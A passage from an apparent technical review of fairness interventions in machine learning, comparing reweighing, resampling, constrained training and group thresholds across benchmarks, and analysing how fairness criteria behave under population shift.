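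By this argument, data interventions that seem interchangeable should work differently. Duplicating a person puts a second copy in the same place, so its effect should fade much as a weight's does. Dropping people, changing labels as massaging does, or rewriting features all change what the network has to fit. Subsampling also loses a lot of data. To balance the four combinations in the loan data, a lender would keep 100 people from each and discard 600 of the 1,000 applicants.

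### Direct comparisons on test data

In their 2019 experiments, Sagawa and colleagues also compared GroupDRO, under nearly equal conditions, with a data intervention that drew training examples from each group with equal probability. All methods could use weight decay and early stopping, but GroupDRO had one extra setting, the size adjustment C. The table gives the worst group's test accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
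|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.7% | 47.8% | 66.4% |
| Equal sampling of groups | 88.0% | 83.3% | 64.8% |
| GroupDRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |

On the two image tasks, equal sampling produced most of the improvement. On MultiNLI it did slightly worse than ordinary training, apparently because it overemphasised one rare group. For convex models, Sagawa and colleagues prove that some set of fixed weights gives the same solution as GroupDRO, although finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem. Such weights may not exist for non-convex models such as neural networks.

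In *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*, Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023) avoided a perfect fit to the training data by retraining only the last layer. They trained the whole network in the ordinary way, froze the other layers, and then retrained the last one with balanced data, an equalised odds penalty, or both. Besides CelebA, they used UTKFace, where the network predicts whether a person is over 35 and the protected attribute is sex. The table gives the equalised odds gap in percentage points, averaged over 20 runs.

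| Method | CelebA training | CelebA test | UTKFace training | UTKFace test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, penalty | 0.0 | 49.9 | 0.2 | 14.1 |
| Last layer, no intervention | 30.8 | 32.7 | 12.6 | 15.2 |
| Last layer, balanced data | 10.0 | 20.7 | 6.9 | 10.4 |
| Last layer, penalty | 17.7 | 15.3 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Last layer, both | 3.1 | 10.7 | 1.1 | 2.6 |

The first row is the clearest case of the perfect-fit problem. Among the last-layer methods, the penalty did better than balanced data on CelebA and worse on UTKFace, while combining the two did best on both. The combination reduced accuracy by about 2 points on CelebA and 1 point on UTKFace, compared with retraining the last layer without any intervention.

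The last-layer runs with and without balancing differed in more than balance. The balanced CelebA set contained all 1,569 blond men from the training and validation data, and the frozen layers had already trained on 1,387 of them. The runs without balancing used only validation images. This difference may explain why the gap grew so much between training and test with balanced data, and it may make balancing look worse than it is. The overfitting may also depend on more than the number of parameters, since retraining any single block except the input layer reduced it too.

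The strongest reported result comes from *Boosting Fair Classifier Generalization through Adaptive Priority Reweighing* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2023). Its method repeatedly retrains the model and raises the weights of subgroups that receive too few favourable predictions. Within each subgroup, it multiplies a person's weight by a factor proportional to exp(−ηφ), where φ is the distance of their score from the decision threshold and η is a constant. People near the threshold therefore count most. This is meant to move their scores away from the threshold, so that small differences between training and test data reverse fewer decisions.

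Hu and colleagues class this as pre-processing and report that it beats objective methods on test data. But the weights respond to the model in every round, which makes it an objective intervention. These are their equality of opportunity gaps for logistic regression on the Adult census data, in percentage points:

| Method | Training gap | Test gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 9.32 | 9.13 |
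| FairBatch | 0.37 | 2.18 |
| Label bias correction (adaptive weights) | 0.01 | 1.19 |
| Covariance constraint | 1.48 | 2.37 |
| FairMixup (penalty on blends of examples) | 0.74 | 1.01 |
| Adaptive priority reweighing | 0.02 | 0.08 |

As in the FairBatch experiments, fixed reweighing widened this gap on Adult, here to 15.01 points on test data.

A test gap of 0.08 points is suspiciously small. The whole Adult dataset contains only about 1,800 high-earning women. Even if all of them were in the test set, their true positive rate would have a standard error of more than 1 point, so a perfectly fair model would usually show a larger gap. The paper also reports gaps of 0.06 and 0.02 points on two other datasets. It reports selecting settings by cross-validation on the training data, but its demographic parity gap of 0.09 on synthetic data is also the lowest value in its grid of test results.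 Some of the advantage over other methods may come from choosing settings that happened to suit the test set.

Adaptive priority reweighing had a much smaller lead on neural networks. When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a network to predict sex from UTKFace photographs, with race as the protected attribute, the method reduced the equalised odds gap from 9.1 points to 5.9, compared with 6.0 for label bias correction, 6.5 for FairBatch and 8.1 for fixed reweighing. For a language model that predicts emotion, it reduced the gap from 28.6 points to 8.0, while fixed weights reduced it to 18.0. Fixed weights still had some effect after 35 to 40 passes through the data, but weights that responded to the model worked better on both tasks.

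## Benchmarks that run the same methods on several model classes

Most of the experiments so far come from papers that introduce a method and compare it with a few others, usually on one kind of model. Benchmarks run many methods on the same data, sometimes with several model classes. Their results are evidence about how methods carry over to other model classes and new samples, but not to new populations, because the test data come from the same population as the training data.

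### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison between a fairness constraint and group thresholds needs the same base learner and the same allowed gap. Suppose a boosted tree trained under a fairness constraint has an accuracy of 82% and an equalised odds gap of 5 points, while a logistic regression with group thresholds has an accuracy of 78% and no gap. The constraint may explain none of the 4-point difference in accuracy, because boosting may have been 2 points more accurate than logistic regression before any intervention, and closing the tree's remaining gap may lower its accuracy by another 2. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that differences in base learners and allowed gaps have distorted earlier comparisons with group thresholds.

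Each method also needs to be tuned equally, because even changing the learning rate can considerably alter a model's fairness. Data preparation matters too. Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) found in *FFB* that the accuracies reported for the Adult census data differed by up to 17 points between papers, far more than most fairness methods lower accuracy.

One split into training and test data is not enough to judge a fairness method. Han and colleagues trained ordinary networks ten times on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, with different splits and random seeds. The equalised odds gap between men and women averaged 14.5 points, with a standard deviation of 11.6. A method that seems to cut this gap from 20 points to 5 on one split may therefore have had no effect. Other datasets have almost no gap to close. On a census task that involves predicting who has moved house, the demographic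 parity gap was below 0.2 points.

Cruz and Hardt leave out German Credit, whose records date from 1973 to 1975, partly because its coding makes it impossible to recover a person's sex. Researchers still use the dataset often, sometimes with sex as the protected attribute.

### Unprocessing

Cruz and Hardt combined four learners (gradient boosting, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression) with five fairness methods. They applied the two data interventions, LFR and the correlation remover, to all four learners, along with the reductions method. They applied the grid-search version of reductions to all but the neural network, and FairGBM only to boosting. Including each learner trained without a fairness method, this made 20 combinations. They trained 50 models with randomly drawn settings for each combination, for a total of 1,000 models per dataset.

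Cruz and Hardt mainly used five prediction tasks from a US census survey, with 0.6 to 2.3 million rows each and four racial groups. They repeated these tasks with only the two largest groups and added a medical survey of about 49,000 people, training 11,000 models in total.

To put such different models on an equal footing, they introduced "unprocessing". Post-processing chooses group thresholds that narrow a model's gap. Unprocessing takes a model that may have been trained for fairness and chooses the group thresholds that give the fewest errors, however large the gap becomes. The full procedure has five steps:

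1. Train all 1,000 models on 60% of the data.
2. Unprocess each model on a validation set, which is another 20%.
3. Select the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, ignoring fairness.
4. Return to that model's scores and choose new thresholds that minimise errors while keeping the equalised odds gap at or below r. Repeat for a series of values of r, one point apart, from zero up to the model's own gap.
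5. On the remaining 20%, compare these thresholded versions with all 1,000 original models.

An ordinary boosted tree might have 82% accuracy and a 25-point gap, while a constrained random forest has 79% accuracy and a 5-point gap. Neither is better on both measures. If unprocessing raises the forest's accuracy to 80.5%, the boosted tree still has the better scores. Cruz and Hardt hypothesize that, in that case, thresholds that cut the tree's gap to 5 points will leave it at least as accurate as the constrained forest.

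Ordinary models barely change when unprocessed, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose the scores are calibrated in each group, so that 70% of people with a score of 0.7 repay, whichever group they belong to. Approving someone with score t has an expected cost of (1 − t) times the cost of a default. Rejecting them has an expected cost of t times the cost of turning away a repayer. The two are equal at

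t = cost of a default / (cost of a default + cost of turning away a repayer)

Group doesn't appear in this formula, so the same threshold is best for everyone. If the two mistakes cost the same, it is 0.5.

Fairness training moves one group's scores relative to another's, and unprocessing moves the thresholds to compensate. On the income task, the constrained and ordinary models formed overlapping clusters after unprocessing. Changing the training objective apparently had little effect on how well the models ranked people. It mainly affected where each group's cutoff fell, which a developer can also adjust after training.

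Step 4 needed a new algorithm because the popular software packages could only make the error rates exactly equal. For each group, Cruz and Hardt's linear program picks a true positive rate and a false positive rate that the group's scores allow, so that neither rate differs by more than r between any two groups. In their worked example, a tolerance of 5 points also removed the need to randomise some decisions.

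### Thresholds on the most accurate model

Before any post-processing, interventions in the training objective did better than interventions in the training data. With boosting as the base learner, the reductions method and FairGBM had the best trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, and which of the two was better varied by task. The correlation remover and LFR did poorly on every task. LFR could reach a small fairness gap, but only by losing a lot of accuracy.

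Setting thresholds on the single most accurate model matched or beat all 1,000 models on every dataset and at every level of fairness, within the 95% confidence intervals. Cruz had earlier led the work on FairGBM, so the result did not favour his own method.

Choosing thresholds also added little to the time needed to train the base model, and solving the linear program usually took a few seconds. FairGBM added relatively little too. The data interventions took longer but stayed within the same order of magnitude. Both versions of the reductions method took ten to a hundred times as long as ordinary boosting.

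The most accurate model was always a form of boosting, but on three tasks it was boosting combined with a fairness method. This was the correlation remover on the commute and employment tasks, and the grid-search reductions method on the moving task. A fairness method can therefore produce good scores even if its decisions are a poor compromise between accuracy and fairness. Cruz and Hardt suggest that the extra computing time may have helped some of the fairness methods.

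These results have several limits. Hardt, Price and Srebro proved in 2016 that thresholds are close to optimal if the underlying scores are close to the best possible. Boosting probably produces such scores on large tables, but there is less reason to expect this on images or text, which Cruz and Hardt did not test. Other researchers have constructed cases in which thresholds do worse than a fairness constraint. On the medical survey, the smallest dataset, the confidence intervals were wide.

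Thresholds also have an advantage because they use each person's group at decision time, which FairGBM and the reductions method don't require. A lender who can't ask applicants for their group therefore can't use thresholds, even though they performed best in the benchmark.

The benchmark is a lopsided test of data interventions against objective interventions. It measures equalised odds, which both versions of the reductions method and FairGBM can target directly, whereas LFR targets demographic parity and the correlation remover targets correlations between group and features. It also omits reweighing and resampling.

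### Why another benchmark found post-processing worse

Islam, Fariha and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion about post-processing in *Through the Data Management Lens*. They compared 18 versions of 13 methods on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit (with sex as the protected attribute). Post-processing was on average 2–5% less accurate than interventions on the training data or objective with the same fairness target.

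Most of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the post-processing methods. Islam and colleagues' equalised odds method used only the model's yes-or-no outputs, not its scores. If a model approves 90% of applicants who would repay in group A and 60% in group B, such a method can equalise the rates by rejecting a third of group A's approved applicants at random, including some of the strongest. A method that uses scores can instead raise group A's threshold, which rejects the weakest. Another of Islam and colleagues' methods also changed predictions for randomly chosen people.

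The base model also differed. Islam and colleagues applied every post-processing method to logistic regression, whereas Cruz and Hardt searched 1,000 models for the best scores. The equalised odds method aimed for exactly equal rates, so it may have lost accuracy by removing a gap that other methods only narrowed.

Islam and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between data and objective interventions when the underlying model was logistic regression. Their data interventions included Kamiran and Calders's resampling, which was among the fastest methods they tested. This is some evidence that not all data interventions perform as poorly as LFR and the correlation remover.

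### Changing the learner under a data intervention

Islam and colleagues also ran the data interventions on Adult with five learners: logistic regression, an SVM, a random forest, nearest neighbours and a neural network. The balance between accuracy and fairness varied considerably across learners. They tested post-processing in the same way, and the balance varied only slightly.

The study chose each learner's settings for ordinary training and kept them for the repaired data, which may account for some of the variation. The paper recommends tuning again for each combination of data intervention and learner. The need to retune weakens the practical case for data interventions, since a bank that receives repaired data from someone else can't assume its usual settings will work. The test didn't include objective interventions, so it can't show whether their results would have varied less.

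In the more recent *IFFair*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested logistic regression and a small neural network on seven datasets. One of their baselines weights each person in inverse proportion to how common their combination of group and label is. Among the 1,000 loan applicants, each of the four combinations would count as 250 people, so the repayment rate would be 50% in both groups. Like reweighing, this makes the labels independent of group, but it also changes the overall repayment rate.

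Yang and colleagues' own method, IFFair, trains an ordinary model. It then estimates how removing each training example would change the model's loss on each group, lowers the weights of examples that worsen the disparity, and retrains. The table gives the neural network's demographic parity gap in percentage points, followed by its accuracy.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Inverse weights | IFFair |
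|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 0.7 / 96.9% | 1.3 / 92.7% | 0.6 / 96.8% |
| German Credit | 13.5 / 76.0% | 25.3 / 76.0% | 4.0 / 79.0% |
| Law school | 3.9 / 90.6% | 4.6 / 77.1% | 2.9 / 90.7% |
| Adult | 19.3 / 84.2% | 20.2 / 80.3% | 17.3 / 84.1% |
| COMPAS | 16.0 / 62.0% | 3.7 / 59.2% | 8.4 / 61.7% |
| Communities and crime | 43.2 / 81.0% | 32.0 / 74.4% | 38.2 / 79.5% |
| Medical expenditure | 11.6 / 85.2% | 8.7 / 78.5% | 7.1 / 85.2% |

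The inverse weights widened the demographic parity gap on four of the seven datasets, even though equal label rates should favour that criterion. They narrowed the equalised odds gap on six. IFFair narrowed both gaps on all seven and never lowered accuracy by more than 1.5 points. But Yang and colleagues were testing their own method and reported only single figures with no measure of spread, which makes the German Credit row especially hard to trust.

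Their two learners are also hard to compare. On the bank data, ordinary logistic regression had an accuracy of 70%, against 97% for the network. But logistic regression had the higher AUC (0.974 against 0.943), so it ranked customers at least as well. The difference in accuracy must come from where the cutoff fell, perhaps because of how the researchers weighted the two classes. Unprocessing would remove this kind of mismatch.

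IFFair also shows that a method can run on two learners without transferring its weights from one to the other. The weights depend on a trained model, so Yang and colleagues recalculated them for the network, using only its last layer. The same applies to the weights that Saini and colleagues evolve with a genetic algorithm.

Saini and colleagues tested evolved weights, fixed reweighing and equal weights on 11 datasets, using a random forest each time. For each of 20 splits, they trained 1,000 models per method, kept those with the best trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, and measured how much of the accuracy-fairness space these covered. With demographic parity as the fairness measure, evolved weights beat both alternatives on 10 datasets. They did so on only two when fairness was measured by how far any group's false negative rate differs from the average. Fixed reweighing was not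 clearly better than equal weights on either fairness measure.

The design favours evolved weights. Within each split, the 1,000 models with fixed or equal weights differ only in their random seed. Those with evolved weights share one seed and differ in how much weight they give each group and label, so they cover a wider range. Saini and colleagues also picked out the best trade-offs on the test data, which favours models that scored well there by chance. They warn that a smaller demographic parity gap isn't always an improvement. In their example, group B's approval rate falls from 75% to 25% while group A's stays at zero. The gap shrinks by 50 points and accuracy is unchanged, but nobody is better off.

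The most direct comparison is still the 2026 evaluation by Boubekraoui and colleagues, in which whether resampling ranked above or below a change to the training objective depended on the model being trained.

### How much results vary between splits

In *Debiasing classifiers*, Agrawal, Pfisterer and colleagues (2020) looked at whether fairness carries over to new data from the same population. They applied reweighing and two post-processing methods to random forests on nine tasks, with 100 train-test splits for each. They did not test any method that builds fairness into the training objective.

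On four of the nine tasks, no method reached full fairness on the test data. Results varied widely between splits, and on many splits the treated model was less fair than the original. The uncertainty in the fairness measure was usually about ten times the uncertainty in accuracy.

Overfitting doesn't explain all of these results. Standard reweighing targets demographic parity, but none of the nine tasks measured it. Five measured the false omission rate, the share of rejected people who would have repaid, and the others used precision, false positive rates or false negative rates. Reweighing therefore did poorly partly because it was judged on criteria it wasn't designed to meet. The third method, a post-processor, also had unreliable results, but this mismatch doesn't explain them because the method targeted whichever criterion the task measured.

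The measure adds noise, especially when rates are low. Agrawal and colleagues divide the lower group rate by the higher, so 1 means perfect fairness. With rates of 4% and 5%, the ratio is 0.8, and if chance reduces the lower rate by one percentage point, the ratio drops to 0.6. With rates of 40% and 50%, the same change reduces the ratio only from 0.8 to 0.78.

They also prove that the sampling variance of a combined measure of error and unfairness includes a term proportional to 1/π, where π is a group's share of the population. Other things being equal, a group that makes up 10% of the data therefore contributes four times as much variance, and twice as much standard error, as it would at 40%. The theorem applies to a fixed classifier, so it explains why fairness is hard to *measure* in small groups but doesn't show that an intervention makes the model itself less stable.

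They suggest intervening at less than full strength. For reweighing, this means moving each weight only part of the way from 1 to its full value. At half strength, the four weights in the loan example become 0.9, 1.1, 1.3 and 0.9. The weighted repayment rates are then 45% and 32.5%, half as far apart as before. Partial strength gave fairer test results than full strength in 12 of the 27 combinations of task and method.

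Islam and colleagues found more stable results than Agrawal and colleagues. Most methods varied little between training sets, apart from a few outliers, and the size of the training set made no great difference. They saw no clear trend by type of intervention. The noisier measures in Agrawal and colleagues' tasks probably explain part of the contrast.

Errors in the training data did more damage. Islam and colleagues corrupted COMPAS records for 50% of African-American defendants and 10% of everyone else, for instance by swapping age with the number of prior convictions. Methods that intervene in the data or the objective typically lost 5–10% in accuracy. Methods that targeted demographic parity stayed within about 5% of their previous fairness, but those that equalised error rates lost 8–20% in fairness. Post-processing was hardly affected unless the errors were in race or the outcome, the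 two columns it uses.

Han and colleagues provide the largest set of results for interventions in the training objective of neural networks, with 45,079 training runs on tables, images and text. On tables and images, fairness varied more than accuracy during training. Stopping once the learning rate had decayed to a very low value gave steadier results. For most methods, a stronger penalty reliably increased fairness but reduced accuracy somewhat. The exception was adversarial debiasing, whose results were scattered and had no consistent relation to the strength setting.

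HSIC, the penalty on statistical dependence, had the best trade-off overall, but it was weaker on images than on tables. It isn't always the best method on tables either, as Laakom and colleagues' COMPAS results showed. Han and colleagues left out data interventions partly because they consider interventions on the training objective more effective, but their benchmark can't test that assumption.

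### Why rankings change with the setting

In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) argue that asking which method is best for a dataset is the wrong question, because the answer depends on choices that most benchmarks fix without discussion. Their benchmark runs ten methods, including resampling, the reductions method and group thresholds, on neural networks and lets the user vary those choices.

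One choice is how to define the groups. Suppose four groups of equal size have these approval rates under two models:

| | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60% | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Model 2 | 54% | 54% | 46% | 46% |

Model 1 is perfectly fair when sex and race are considered separately, with an average of 50% for each sex and each race, while Model 2 has an 8-point gap by race. Across the four combinations of sex and race, Model 1 has a 20-point gap and Model 2 still has an 8-point gap. The number of groups also affects the measured gap. On Cruz and Hardt's income task, the most accurate model had an equalised odds gap of 38 points with four racial groups and 16 with two.

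Benchmark designers also choose whether to measure fairness on scores or on decisions. Penalties usually act on scores and the reductions method acts on decisions, so each has an advantage when the benchmark measures what that method acts on. If a loan officer sees the score and makes the final decision, equal approval rates at a fixed threshold may not be the right test.

If the test labels share the bias of the training labels, a fairer model will look less accurate even when it is closer to the truth. Defrance and colleagues therefore include a dataset of 856 pupils with two sets of labels. They train models on people's predictions of how each pupil would do, then test those models against how the pupils actually did.

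The fairness criterion probably matters most for comparing data with objective interventions. The table shows what each benchmark tested.

| Benchmark | Learners | Data interventions | Objective interventions | Fairness criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruz and Hardt | Boosting, random forest, network, logistic regression | LFR, correlation remover | Reductions, FairGBM | Equalised odds |
| Islam and colleagues | Logistic regression; five learners in one test | Resampling and four others | Five, none in the five-learner test | Several |
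| Agrawal and colleagues | Mainly random forest | Reweighing | None | Error rates and precision, not parity |
| Saini and colleagues | Random forest | Reweighing, evolved weights | None | Parity, false negative rates |
| Yang and colleagues | Logistic regression, network | Inverse weights, IFFair and others | None on the network | Four, including parity |
| Han and colleagues | Networks | None | Penalties, adversarial methods | Nine |
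| Defrance and colleagues | Networks | Resampling and three others | Five, including reductions | Seven |

Islam and colleagues point out that changing the training data can't easily equalise error rates, because a model's errors aren't known until it has been trained. Benchmarks that measure equalised odds therefore favour methods that change the training objective.

Demographic parity is a fairer test of fixed weights, and their effect on it seems to depend on the learner. Reweighing more than halved the demographic parity gap when Roh and colleagues used it with logistic regression on Adult. It made no clear difference to the gap in Saini and colleagues' random forests, and Yang and colleagues' inverse weights narrowed the gap on only three of seven datasets with a neural network. The datasets and weights differ, so this is not a controlled comparison. But one would expect this pattern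 if flexible learners fit their training data so closely that the weights lose much of their influence.

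## What theory says about fairness after the population changes

In the benchmarks, the training and test data came from the same population. A lender that opens branches in another city, or keeps a model for ten years, will use the model on a different population. Whether the model stays fair depends mostly on what has changed and which fairness criterion the developer chose, and often less on whether the developer changed the data or the objective.

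### Four kinds of shift

Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*, classify shifts by which part of the joint distribution of features, group and label changes. Four kinds matter most for fairness:

- Group shares: more applicants come from group B, but the members of each group look and repay as before.
- Label rates within groups: fewer people in group B repay, but its repayers and its defaulters each look as before.
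- Features: incomes fall, but people with a given income repay as often as before.
- Labelling practice: the same people apply, but the lender now records a default after 30 days without payment instead of 90.

The table shows what happens to the criteria if the model itself stays the same and bases its decisions on people's features.

| What changes | Demographic parity | Equality of opportunity and equalised odds |
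|---|---|---|
| Group shares | Holds | Hold |
| Label rates within groups | Can fail | Hold |
| Features | Can fail | Can fail |
| Labelling practice | Holds | Can fail |

Demographic parity depends only on the features within each group, so changing people's labels doesn't affect it. Equalised odds depends on the features of each group's repayers and defaulters, so changing the number of each doesn't affect it. A change in features can break any criterion. If group B's repayers were mostly homeowners and are now mostly renters, a model that approves homeowners will have a lower true positive rate for group B. Barrainkua and colleagues note that most real shifts combine several kinds, so the "holds" entries describe the best case.

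Suppose a rule has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups. If p is the share of a group that is truly positive, the rule accepts

0.8p + 0.2(1 − p)

of that group. With half of each group positive, it accepts 50% of both. If group B's share of positives falls to 30%, its acceptance rate falls to 38%. Equalised odds still holds exactly, but there is now a demographic parity gap of 12 points. The gap equals the difference between the true and false positive rates (0.6) times the difference in label rates (0.2).

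*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves in general that equalised odds transfers exactly under this kind of shift, while other criteria can change. The same arithmetic explains an older impossibility result in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), that a model can satisfy both equalised odds and demographic parity only if the groups have equal label rates or the predictions are useless.

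A correction for demographic parity can also overshoot. In the loan data, the most accurate way to reach parity was to approve all 100 of group B's repayers and 100 of its 300 defaulters. Suppose group B's repayment rate then rises from 25% to 50%, the same as group A's, and the model still approves all of group B's repayers and a third of its defaulters. It now approves 67% of group B and 50% of group A. One in six of its decisions about group B is wrong, even though a perfect classifier would now satisfy parity.

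### Weights and representations from the old population

Reweighing has the same problem because its weights come from a table of counts. In the example with 50% positives in each group, label and group were independent, so every weight was 1 and reweighing did nothing. Once group B's share of positives falls to 30%, the correct weights are different (assuming groups of equal size):

| Group and label | Old weight | New weight |
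|---|---|---|
| A, positive | 1 | 0.80 |
| A, negative | 1 | 1.20 |
| B, positive | 1 | 1.33 |
| B, negative | 1 | 0.86 |

A lender that collects new data but keeps the old weights will train on weighted label rates of 50% and 30%, a disparity that reweighing should remove. The opposite error occurs in the loan data if group B's repayment rate rises to 50%. The old weights of 1.6 for its repayers and 0.8 for its defaulters then give it a weighted repayment rate of 67%, compared with 40% for group A.

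*Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) argues that no representation designed in advance can guarantee demographic parity, because parity depends on who applies. The applicants to a university programme change every term, and a lender's applicants differ between branches and loan sizes. A representation that gave everyone the same record would guarantee parity, but it would be useless. This limits the appeal of learned representations, which Zemel and colleagues imagined an impartial party building and handing to any number of vendors. Papers that report success usually give the designer access to the distribution on which they then test fairness.

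### Adjusting the data before constraining the objective

Roh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts*, study changes in the relationship between label and group. They measure it with the ordinary correlation coefficient, which for a yes-or-no label and two groups is

ρ = [P(A, Y=1) P(B, Y=0) − P(B, Y=1) P(A, Y=0)] / √[P(Y=1) P(Y=0) P(A) P(B)]

For the 1,000 loan applicants, ρ is (0.3 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.3)/0.24 = 0.25. If the group sizes and the overall repayment rate stay fixed, ρ is proportional to the difference between the groups' repayment rates.

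A higher correlation makes demographic parity more expensive, because the model has to give more people a decision that contradicts their label. For equalised odds there is no such limit in theory, since a perfect classifier satisfies it, but Roh and colleagues found a worse trade-off in practice there too. They also prove that a model whose demographic parity and equalised odds gaps are both at most ε must satisfy

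(difference in label rates) × (true positive rate − false positive rate) ≤ 2ε

In the example with label rates of 50% and 30%, the left side is 0.12, so at least one gap must be 6 percentage points or more.

Roh and colleagues present these results as limits on objective interventions, but strictly, the results apply to any classifier on a given population, however it was trained. The weakness specific to objective interventions is that they take the training data as given, so they find the best compromise for the old correlation, which may be a poor one for the new correlation.

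Their remedy is to resample the data before the constrained training:

1. Collect the group and label, but not the features, of a sample of people from the new population.
2. Estimate the difference in label rates there, as a single number or a range.
3. Find new shares for the four combinations of group and label that produce this difference. They should be as close as possible to the old shares, measured by the sum of squared changes, and the overall label rate and group sizes may move only by set amounts.
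4. Draw a new training set with those shares, and run any objective intervention on it.

The problem in step 3 is not convex, so the method solves a convex approximation. Suppose the difference in repayment rates halves in the new population, from 25 points to 12.5, and the lender keeps the group sizes and overall repayment rate fixed. The new training set has 270 repayers and 330 defaulters from group A, and 130 repayers and 270 defaulters from group B. Reweighing at half strength gives the same weighted counts. Full reweighing would remove the whole difference from the training data, although the new population still has a difference of 12.5 points.

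In the main experiments, the difference in label rates was half as large in the test data as in the training data, and the resampling step used the exact test value. The table shows demographic parity for logistic regression, measured as the largest difference between a group's acceptance rate and the overall rate.

| Data and objective intervention | Objective only | With reweighing | With matched resampling |
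|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, covariance constraint | 0.038 | 0.079 | 0.034 |
| Synthetic, adversarial debiasing | 0.032 | 0.087 | 0.017 |
| Synthetic, FairBatch | 0.048 | 0.055 | 0.003 |
| COMPAS, covariance constraint | 0.050 | 0.068 | 0.037 |
| COMPAS, adversarial debiasing | 0.054 | 0.092 | 0.045 |
| COMPAS, FairBatch | 0.038 | 0.094 | 0.027 |

Adding reweighing made every intervention on the training objective less fair, while matched resampling made every one fairer. With FairBatch on the synthetic data, resampling did as well as training on the test distribution. The gains on COMPAS are less certain. The covariance constraint's improvement of 1.3 points is smaller than the standard deviation of about 2 points across five runs. When the goal was both demographic parity and equalised odds, resampling made adversarial debiasing slightly worse on COMPAS.

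The benefit grew with the size of the shift. When the test data kept only 10% of the original difference in label rates, FairBatch alone had a disparity of 0.108 on the synthetic data, and adding resampling reduced it to 0.003. The estimate need not be exact. When the true figure was 60%, resampling still improved fairness as long as the assumed figure was above 30%.

Roh and colleagues also trained on Adult census data from the 1990s and tested on census data from the 2010s, where the features had changed as well. From 1,000 people in the newer data, they estimated a difference in label rates of 14.0 points, close to the true 14.7, and their method again beat the objective interventions alone. They were somewhat lucky to get so close, because an estimate from a sample of this size has a standard error of about 3 points. A lender would also find such a sample harder to obtain than a researcher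 using old census data, because it must wait until new borrowers have repaid or defaulted and never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

### When a constraint corrects a skewed sample

The population a model is used on can also differ from the training data because the data never represented it properly. In *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2021) ask whether imposing a fairness constraint when training on a skewed sample makes the model more accurate on the unskewed population. They describe each model by its risk profile, which lists its average loss on each group. They assume that a model's risk profile is the same in both populations and that only the groups' shares differ.

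Take first a constraint that requires the same average loss in both groups, which they call risk parity. Suppose ordinary training gives an error of 10% for the majority and 30% for the minority, while the constrained model has an error of 18% for both. The constraint improves overall accuracy when the majority's share of the new population is below

(30 − 18) / (30 − 10) = 0.6

When the majority group makes up 50% of the population, the ordinarily trained model has an overall error of 20% and the constrained model has 18%. When the majority's share is 80%, the ordinary model's error falls to 14%, while the constrained model's stays at 18%. If the constraint equalises the groups' error rates without lowering the minority's, the constrained model is not more accurate in any population.

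A stronger result holds if the most accurate model for the unskewed population is itself fair. With risk parity, training on the skewed sample then recovers that model however badly the sample misrepresents the group shares. The reason is simple. If a model has the same average loss in both groups, its overall loss doesn't depend on how many people belong to each, so the skewed and unskewed populations rank all the fair models in the same order. (The theorem allows random mixtures of models, such as those from the reductions method.)

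The same argument works for a version of equalised odds that requires the groups to have equal average loss among positives and equal average loss among negatives, if the *overall* share of positives is correct. The sample can have too few positives from one group if it has enough extra positives from the other to compensate. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because recovery is still possible without it if the remaining skew is small enough.

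One of their examples, a data-collection process that discards some of the disadvantaged group's positives, breaks the simple condition because it also lowers the overall share of positives. If 100 of group B's repayers were missing from the loan data, the true overall repayment rate would be 45% (500 out of 1,100) instead of the 40% in the data. The theorem implies that a lender who knew the true overall rate could correct for this by giving all repayers slightly more weight, without knowing how many came from each group. The constraint would then correct the rest of the skew. The theorem doesn't guarantee this result if the lender takes only one of the two steps.

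The assumption that the best model for the new population is fair is demanding, and it doesn't guarantee that constrained training will help. Maity and colleagues construct a case in which the assumption holds, but constrained training does worse on that population than ordinary training because the sample is skewed in an unhelpful direction.

They tested the theory with logistic regression and the reductions method, comparing a tight equalised odds constraint with a loose one. In simulated data, the minority made up between 2% and 50% of the training sample, and positives and negatives were always equally common. The tightly constrained model's accuracy on the balanced population barely changed as the minority's share varied. When that share was 2%, the loosely constrained model misclassified all of the minority's negatives, so its accuracy on that population was close to 75%.

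For COMPAS, they formed four groups from sex and race and built a balanced test set with equal numbers from each, keeping the overall reoffending rate the same. These are average accuracies over 100 splits:

| Constraint | Balanced test set | Test set with the original group shares |
|---|---|---|
| Tight | 65.2% | 66.0% |
| Loose | 63.4% | 66.8% |

A benchmark that uses only the original group shares would show the constraint lowering accuracy by 0.8 points and would miss the 1.8-point gain on the balanced population. The Adult data showed the same pattern. The experiment did not include a data intervention. A developer who knows the new group shares could reweight the sample to match them. The constraint is most useful to someone who doesn't know the shares but has good reason to think that the best model is fair.

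### Removing information about the group

Many methods for deep networks try to remove group information from the network's internal features, for example by training against an adversary. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) ask when this can make diagnoses more accurate for each group. They divide a medical image's features into those that the disease causes, such as a skin lesion, and those that reflect the group, such as the colour of the surrounding skin. They call a dataset of such images unbiased if skin colour adds nothing to a prediction already based on the lesion.

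Three kinds of disparity can make a dataset biased:

- Presentation: the disease looks different in different groups.
- Prevalence: the disease is more common in one group.
- Annotation: doctors label the same condition differently depending on the group.

These are differences between groups in one dataset. If they are absent where the hospital uses the model, then the features, label rates or labelling practice have shifted.

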